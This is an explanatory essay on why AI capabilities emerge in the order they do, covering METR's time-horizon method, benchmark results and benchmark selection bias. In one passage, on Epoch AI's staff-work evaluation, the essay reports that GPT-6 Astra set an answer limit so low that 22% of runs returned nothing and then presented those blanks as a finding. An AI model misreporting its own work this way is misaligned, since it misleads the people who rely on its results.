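# Which AI capabilities emerge first, and why

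## What it means for one capability to come before another

By most accounts, AI systems became strong at programming, mathematics and finding flaws in software before they became strong at driving, operating a desktop computer or judging which research idea is worth pursuing. This order surprises many people, since an office clerk needs far less schooling than a number theorist. Roboticists know a version of it as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people do without effort is often the hardest thing to automate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting profile of abilities "jagged", citing expert-level answers in mathematics and science alongside trouble counting the objects in a picture.

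Two results from November 2026 show how wide the gap can be. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

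In the same month, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reported results for nine models on 300 everyday computer tasks. A typical task is to add a table of team members at the end of a document, with the header row in bold, or to fill in the missing totals in an inventory spreadsheet. People who knew the basics of the software but had never seen the tasks took about 200 seconds per task and succeeded 77.3% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 68.5% of the time. On Apple computers, the best model reached 54.2%, compared with 79.8% for people, and on Apple's phone system 41.7%, compared with 75.2%. In a mock banking app, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a mock travel app, another made five bookings, including one duplicate, and missed a required one.

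The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. People failed almost a quarter of these tasks too. The test also made the models work from screenshots, and its desktop instructions ruled out shell commands and scripts, which a strong programmer would use. On Linux, the three leading models all beat the human score. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, found that a model completed simulated clerical jobs correctly when the prompt spelled out the rules. Scores are also rising. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop workflows, compared with 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

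So current models can do office work, but unevenly. *EverydayBench* (2026) counts an everyday digital task as passed only if the overall grade is at least 85% and no component falls below a set floor. The two best agents passed 54.55% of tasks, and fewer than a third of all runs passed, even though average quality was often high. After using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining gaps are no longer due to simple errors. Paying the same bill twice is a simple error, but Shen and colleagues did not test that model.

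Expert steering can account for only part of the mathematical record. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited AI in its headline, but Alpöge steered Claude through months of work, according to the press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The same coverage reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

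### Basic terms

A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can complete at a stated level of success. By this definition, "programming" is a capability only once someone specifies which programs the system must write and how often they must work. A *benchmark*, such as OS-Omni, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An *agent* is a model that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

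Developers train most current models in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. *Optimisation pressure* is the compute, data, staff time and repeated trials that developers devote to improving performance on a particular kind of task. Two equally difficult skills can emerge years apart if one received far more optimisation pressure.

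A capability "emerges" when systems gain it, whether quickly or slowly. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

### Four meanings of "first"

Someone who says that programming came before desktop work could have any of four events in mind.

One capability can come before another by being *demonstrated* first. In a demonstration, a system does the thing once, perhaps after many failed attempts or with an expert's help. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an impressive demonstration in this sense.

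Another is the point at which a system *matches human experts on a test*. When a system reaches that point depends a lot on whose scores are used. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that some leading models match or exceed the human baseline on particular benchmarks. It uses the baselines provided by each benchmark's creators, and identifies only two of them as expert scores. The people tested for OS-Omni had basic software skills, so beating them is easier than beating an experienced office manager.

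A system may also become *reliable enough to use unsupervised*, meaning that nobody checks its output before it takes effect. The success rate this requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable in a system that sorts holiday photographs but would be disastrous in one that drives a car.

Finally, a capability may become *widely used*. That depends on skill, but also on price, habit, law and whether someone is available to catch mistakes.

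### Programming, from code completion to day-long tasks

In programming these events did not even happen in the order one would expect.

OpenAI demonstrated Codex, a model for writing code, in 2021. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 48 studies, reports that Codex solved 28.8% of the short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark with one attempt at each. With a hundred attempts at each, it produced at least one correct answer for 70.2%. The gap between these results shows the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Products built on such models began by completing the line or function that a programmer had started. GitHub Copilot, the best known of them, went from research prototype to mainstream professional tool in roughly two years.

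The date when AI matches people at a skill depends on the test used. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed close to the middle of the field in simulated programming contests. But when SWE-bench was introduced, in a paper presented at a 2024 conference, the best model solved only about 2% of its 2,294 real problem reports from software projects. Contest puzzles are short and self-contained, while a real repair may involve several files and has to leave the rest of the program working.

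A stronger case for parity dates from 2025. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The people METR paid to attempt tasks of that length also succeeded about half the time, so by that comparison the model had caught up. But Epoch AI, another research group, pointed out that many of the human failures came from missing expertise or from giving up early, partly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. The comparison therefore understates human ability.

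In the same 2025 figures, raising the required success rate to 80% shortened the tasks a model could complete from an hour to about 15 minutes. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 99% gave less than a minute, though METR had cautioned that its data were too limited for estimates at such high success rates. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents reliably finished some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year before.

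*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend line to the models released before coding agents took off. All eight later frontier models were above that line, typically handling tasks 3.6 times as long as it predicted. If the newer trend holds, agents will reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks around December 2026. A working day is a fifth of a working week, so that trend reaches day-long tasks a little over two doublings earlier. By late 2026, agents do often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. According to the paper, its dates apply to benchmark tasks and do not establish when agents could reliably build and maintain a complete product.

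AI models can so far be used unsupervised only for some small jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, by the standards staff apply to a colleague. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these blanks as a finding about the models under study. However, Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the group dropped chart-making from the evaluation and now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise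 in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

Developers adopted AI tools widely before the tools were reliable. According to Alenezi, about 76% of developers reported using them in 2024 and 84% in 2025, while their stated trust in the output fell. An unreliable assistant is probably still useful to programmers because they can easily catch its mistakes by running the code, and discard whatever fails.

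### How the order changes with the meaning

Whether programming or mathematics comes first depends on which event one picks. Programming came into wide use years earlier, but formal proof is arguably ahead in unsupervised reliability. A system that fails at ninety-nine proofs and succeeds at the hundredth can discard the failures automatically, because Lean rejects them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to read 17 million lines. Large programs rarely come with such a conclusive check, because their tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write down.

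The reversal is starker for driving. Waymo began selling driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, the year before Codex was released. Driving therefore came before programming if the measure is unsupervised use, at least in one city, but it is still far behind in how widely it is used.

The order also varies between developers. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Any single order of capabilities therefore summarizes results from companies that made different choices.

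### Five explanations

Researchers and commentators have offered five main explanations for the order in which capabilities emerge. The *training data* explanation is that public text contains a vast amount of code and mathematics but very little record of how people click through an expenses form. The *checkability* explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can judge correctly, quickly and cheaply. The *investment* explanation is that companies improve the skills that sell or that speed up their own research. The *transfer* explanation is that training on one kind of task can improve performance on another, so some capabilities may arrive as by-products. The *selective measurement* explanation is the suspicion that part of the order comes from the choice of tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*,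 deliberately left government and real estate out of their benchmark and chose fields where they expect AI to matter most. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, a measure based on chess would have credited the machines of the early 1990s with tasks lasting hours or days.

All five explanations can be true at once, so the useful question is how much each explains. Looking at programming doesn't help answer this, because every explanation predicts that programming should come early. Public code is plentiful, tests can check much of it, customers pay for it, programming is closely related to mathematics, and benchmark makers favor it. It is more informative to look at capabilities for which the explanations predict different things.

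Desktop work is one such case. Every OS-Omni task comes with a program that checks the final state of the machine, yet the models still do badly on Apple's systems. This does not count strongly against checkability as an explanation, because the tasks took a lot of labor to make. Graduate students spent about 2,800 hours writing and double-checking the 300 tasks, or more than nine hours per task. Google's Gemini 4 also scored 95.8% on Linux, compared with 18.8% on Apple's phone system, although Shen and colleagues had adjusted the tasks to comparable difficulty and people scored about the same on both. Developers may have given their models far more practice on Linux, because it runs on almost any rented server while the Apple tasks need Apple hardware. Richer training data about Linux would predict the same gap, and Shen and colleagues did not test which of the two is responsible.

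## The order as measured: how long a task AI can finish in each field

Percentage scores cannot show which capability is ahead, because benchmark makers decide how hard to make their tests. A model might score 90% on simple desktop errands and 30% on research mathematics while being much further along in mathematics. Comparing fields requires a common unit, and the best known is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

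The unit describes how much work a task is for a person, not how long the AI runs. Agents that succeed at a task usually finish it several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

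The first step is to measure how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related work. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. For the rest, they used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

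Next, each model attempts each task, about eight times in the original study. A program scores every attempt, and the team converts the score to success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, success means reaching a threshold based on human performance.

The team then fits a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of task length. It starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

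p = σ(β · log₂(h / t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the task length at which the fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The slope determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e to the power β.

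METR's average slope on its software tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

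Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of the answers right when there are four options. If c is the probability of guessing correctly, the formula becomes:

p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h / t))

With four answer options, the curve falls towards 25% instead of zero as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model gets 62.5% right, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

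A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

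This pattern also complicates a simple theory of why length matters. Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole, success should decay exponentially with length. The 50% horizon would then work like a radioactive half-life. But a constant risk of failure per minute would give a model with a two-hour horizon roughly even odds on each two-hour task, not certain success on some and certain failure on others. It would also make 80% horizons about a third as long as 50% horizons, and the measured gap is larger.

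The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. For a model with a one-hour horizon, exponential decay implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 implies 18 seconds.

### Nine benchmarks compared in 2025

Kwa and colleagues had measured only software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR extended the comparison to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, using published scores on nine benchmarks.

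The best models' horizons were similar across graduate-level science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and realistic software work. They ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Growth was among the fastest on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, where horizons doubled about every three months.

Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, as measured on OSWorld and WebArena, which test models on ordinary desktop programs and websites. If a horizon of about 100 minutes is typical for software, that means one to two and a half minutes for computer use. But computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as those for software. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

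METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it mostly studied fields that AI is relatively good at, and none covered the main skills of managers or nurses.

To fit both the horizon and the slope, METR needs a model's results on individual tasks, or at least on groups of easy and hard ones. Many benchmarks had only an overall percentage available, so for those METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the formula would predict that percentage.

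Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and a model scores 50%. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of four minutes predicts success rates of 77%, 50% and 23%, which average 50%, so the estimate is four minutes. The assumed slope doesn't affect this estimate, but it matters a lot when the score is high. A model that scores 90% on the same test has a horizon of about 77 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but about 29 minutes if the slope is 1.2. Both horizons are much longer than the longest task in the test.

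METR checked the shortcut against its own software tasks, where it had full data. The shortcut and the full method usually agreed to within 25% and always to within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut overstated the horizon of the strongest model. METR considers its figure for OSWorld highly uncertain, because it had only overall scores and no comparable benchmark to check them against.

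Some of the human times were improvised too. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, Kwa built a small app and timed himself. For the mock AIME, he used the exam's time limit as a starting point. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, the share of tasks that people had completed, because tasks that people often fail are harder than their length suggests. METR used a different method for Tesla's data, and noted that the average time between failures is already a valid measure for driving.

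A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, so METR set aside any benchmark where the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, an absurd measure of its skill. The long videos may have contained a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos need no more reasoning steps than questions about short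 ones. People can also skip through a video, so its running time is a poor guide to how long they would need to answer.

Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

### Gaps in level and gaps in rate

Computer use had a much shorter horizon than software, but its horizon was growing just as fast. Driving's horizon was growing more slowly than software's. A chart for a single date doesn't show these growth rates, which lead to very different horizons over time.

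If a field's horizon is 50 times shorter than software's and both double every four months, the field will reach software's present horizon in about 23 months, because a factor of 50 is about 5.64 doublings. Both the ratio between the horizons and the 23-month delay stay constant as long as the two fields keep doubling at that rate.

METR's own data are roughly consistent with this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of three to five minutes on software tasks. Two years later, the horizon for computer use was still slightly shorter than that.

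If a field's horizon doubles every 20 months while software's doubles every four, then in two years software's horizon becomes 64 times longer (six doublings) and the slower field's becomes 2.3 times longer (1.2 doublings). The gap between them grows by a factor of 28. The slower field would need about 113 months, or more than nine years, to make up the original factor of 50, and software would have moved much further ahead by then.

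If computer use had a two-minute horizon in March 2025 and that horizon kept doubling every four months, it should have reached about an hour by November 2026. The scores that Shen and colleagues reported that month, on tasks that took people about 200 seconds, allow a rough check. With a slope of 0.6, Gemini 4's 95.8% on Linux implies a horizon of about two hours, while the best score on Apple's phone system, 41.7%, implies about two minutes, roughly where the whole field was in early 2025. The Linux figure extrapolates to tasks 37 times longer than those in the test, so it shows only that the tasks were too short to find the model's limit. The prediction may well have been right for Linux, but the results differ too much between systems for a single horizon to describe computer use.

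### Software horizons since 2025

Software has the longest series of measurements. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. It grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, using a new suite of 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days under the old suite to 131 under the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the change came from the tasks, not from new models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a reasonable change in the choice of tasks can shorten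 the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

The table shows estimates on the new suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after she joined METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
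| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the model could not do. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

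METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, with new evaluations of public models. It added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. The headline numbers reached the press through the technology news site The Information. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays them, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier seven-month doubling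 rate.

At the same rate, a field that lags software by a factor of 50 is about 20 months behind instead of 23, provided that the field has sped up as well. If only software has sped up, the lagging field is also improving more slowly than software. The 2025 data are not enough to tell which has happened.

### How errors in human times affect the order

This method depends on how long people take to do each task, which is hard to determine. METR ran a small experiment using changes it needed in its own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

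A factor of 18 is large enough to change the order of fields that are close together. Mathematics, science questions and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in 2025, and METR chose the reference person separately for each. For the AIME, it assumed a contestant in roughly the top 250 in the United States. Times from the very best contestants would have given shorter horizons. The 2025 data therefore cannot show whether mathematics was ahead of programming. Horizons in these fields were 40 to 100 times longer than in computer use, and choosing different reference people would probably not close that gap.

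METR's estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. In a re-analysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 40-hour horizon might be 17 hours or 92. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But an error of 2.3 times is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would change the date at which models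 reach a given horizon by about four months.

Errors in human task times matter more when they differ between short and long tasks, because they then change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times were estimates for an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates fall furthest below the time a contractor would need on the easier repairs. That would make the weaker, older models look worse than they were and exaggerate later growth. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias in METR's data, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

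More basically, equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. The standard formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard method did.

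Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that software horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes the ratios between fields' horizons harder to interpret. If computer use had a similar flat stretch, its horizon could grow from two minutes to half an hour very quickly. This is a guess, because their data cover only software tasks.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved at similar rates on both.

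Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's time horizons on real work are far shorter, and grow far more slowly, than benchmark-based estimates. He compared published figures on AI's performance on research work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he derived from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. For September 2026, his benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matched the estimates to the models in use, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

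These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is a conversion from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, a slope of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about eight hours. That is 40 times OpenAI's figure for real work, instead of 133 times. Some real tasks may also be impossible as set, an objection Naam addresses. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon most. If 15% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be about five times shorter. With both adjustments, real work would still be several times harder than METR's tasks.

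Naam's claim about the rate matters more for the order of capabilities, because a slower rate would mean that the gap between AI's performance on tidy benchmark tasks and on ordinary work is steadily widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. But four months is only slightly longer than one doubling at METR's current rate, which is too short to establish a different trend.

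## How the choice of benchmarks shapes the apparent order

Naam complains that benchmarks are easier than real work in the same field. The choice of fields can mislead too. METR could compare time horizons only in fields that already had benchmarks, and those fields aren't a random sample.

### Which tasks get a benchmark

A task becomes a benchmark only if somebody cares enough to fund the testing and has an easy way to score the results. The scoring requirement rules out many tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave the example of creative fiction, where it is very hard to write a program that checks whether a story is good. Benchmark builders also want scores that will change soon, because a test on which every model scores zero cannot rank the models. METR warned that people may choose benchmarks in fields where progress is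 likely within months of publication. That would bias METR's own comparison towards fast-moving fields.

Benchmarks fall out of use when scores on them stop changing. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traced this for MMLU, a test of general knowledge from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and later models reached about 90%. Roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores, and researchers wrote harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. Tests on which scores stay near zero probably fall out of use too, but these are harder to trace because few people cite them.

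Publishing a benchmark can also affect how later models are developed. As METR noted, a test that is easy to score is also easy to train on. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's public task descriptions would let a company commission practice material on the same topics. The post does not accuse anyone of doing so, since companies have their own reasons to train on programming and security problems. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that METR's curve may influence AI companies even if nobody trains on the test. They may treat it as the pace they have to match, as chip makers did with Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep improving at a steady exponential rate. Neither post estimates how large these effects are.

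Some benchmarks instead make models look less capable than they are. METR considered adding visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI to its comparison, but cautioned that some were designed to be harder for AI than for people. Including those puzzles would understate models' visual ability.

An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose there are ten fields of work. AI's time horizon doubles every 4 months in three of them and every 20 months in the other seven, which were roughly the 2025 rates for software and for Tesla's driving system. That is 3 doublings a year in the fast fields and 0.6 in the slow ones, so the true average is:

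(3 × 3 + 7 × 0.6) / 10 = 1.32 doublings a year

Now suppose that benchmarks cover all three fast fields but only one of the slow ones. The measured average is:

(3 × 3 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 2.4 doublings a year

At the measured average, a horizon would grow 28-fold in two years. At the true average, it would grow about 6-fold.

The measurements in this example and the order of the four tested fields are correct, but the chart gives a wrong impression of which fields are typical. Its one slow field seems to be an exception that needs a special explanation, although seven in ten fields are slow.

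### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

The real imbalance in what benchmarks cover is large. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. They sampled from benchmarks that had many similar tasks, which left 10,288 tasks. A language model then matched each task to the kinds of work and the skills involved. In a manual check of 90 matches, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

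The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields got very little attention even though most of their work is done on a computer.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

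Skills showed the same pattern. Benchmarks mostly tested getting information and working with computers, and barely tested interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, had tasks in 8.7% of the domains of work. GDPval, a set of 220 professional assignments, had tasks in 47.8%, more than almost any other benchmark in the collection.

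Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", because builders favor work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. They infer this from the pattern and do not test it against alternatives. Builders may also favor programming because they know it best or because, as the paper concedes, software can do other kinds of work. The collection also leaves out written exams in law or medicine, since it includes only tests in which an agent acts in an interactive environment.

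When few benchmarks cover a field, nobody knows whether it comes early or late in the order. Wang and colleagues gathered records of agents' runs in which success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks needed more steps, while agents coped better with complex design tasks. The records mix different agents and benchmarks, so they can't establish that design is ahead, but they are a reason not to assume that agents are strongest in the most tested field.

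### Why METR concentrated on software

METR's best-known measurements come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein explained that METR is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, which depend heavily on skill in those fields. AI companies also concentrate on these fields, so METR's tests stay close to what the companies are trying to improve. Work in these fields is also easier to score automatically, and METR's staff are software engineers.

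Rein called it "basically a legitimate concern" that METR's choice of software tasks overstates what AI can do in other fields. He replied that if the training methods are general, companies should find it fairly easy to apply them elsewhere once there is a commercial reason. METR's software tasks cannot test this prediction. The focus on risk would justify METR's choice on its own. But software also gets developers' attention and is easy to score, so the best-documented trend in AI comes from a field where fast progress was especially likely.

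Even within software, there is little data. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but at none of the six between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. METR's fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such contests for safety reasons. If so, caution about one dangerous skill lowered the model's measured horizon, which many people treat as a measure of general ability.

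The same problem returned with longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the whole series cannot be fixed. He calculates that METR's main set of software tasks had about three successful human attempts per task. METR found most of the people through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which could reward slow work despite the bonuses for speed. Witkin also found public solutions for 11 of the 35 task groups he could identify, so models may have memorized some answers.

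His objection to the human times is weaker than it looks, because ErnestScribbler's re-analysis found that errors in those times barely change the growth rate. Memorized answers are a more serious problem, since nobody knows which results they inflated. Still, the trend has held up better than the individual estimates. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee and another commenter replaced the logistic curve with different methods, and both still found exponential growth. One of these methods estimated each success rate using only tasks of similar length. Cotra does not take the exact horizon of Opus 4.6 literally either, but she notes that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

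### When passing the test is not doing the job

Benchmarks can also mislead about the fields they do cover if the automatic score checks only part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent attempted 18 real requests for changes to two open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each. The agent could not see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

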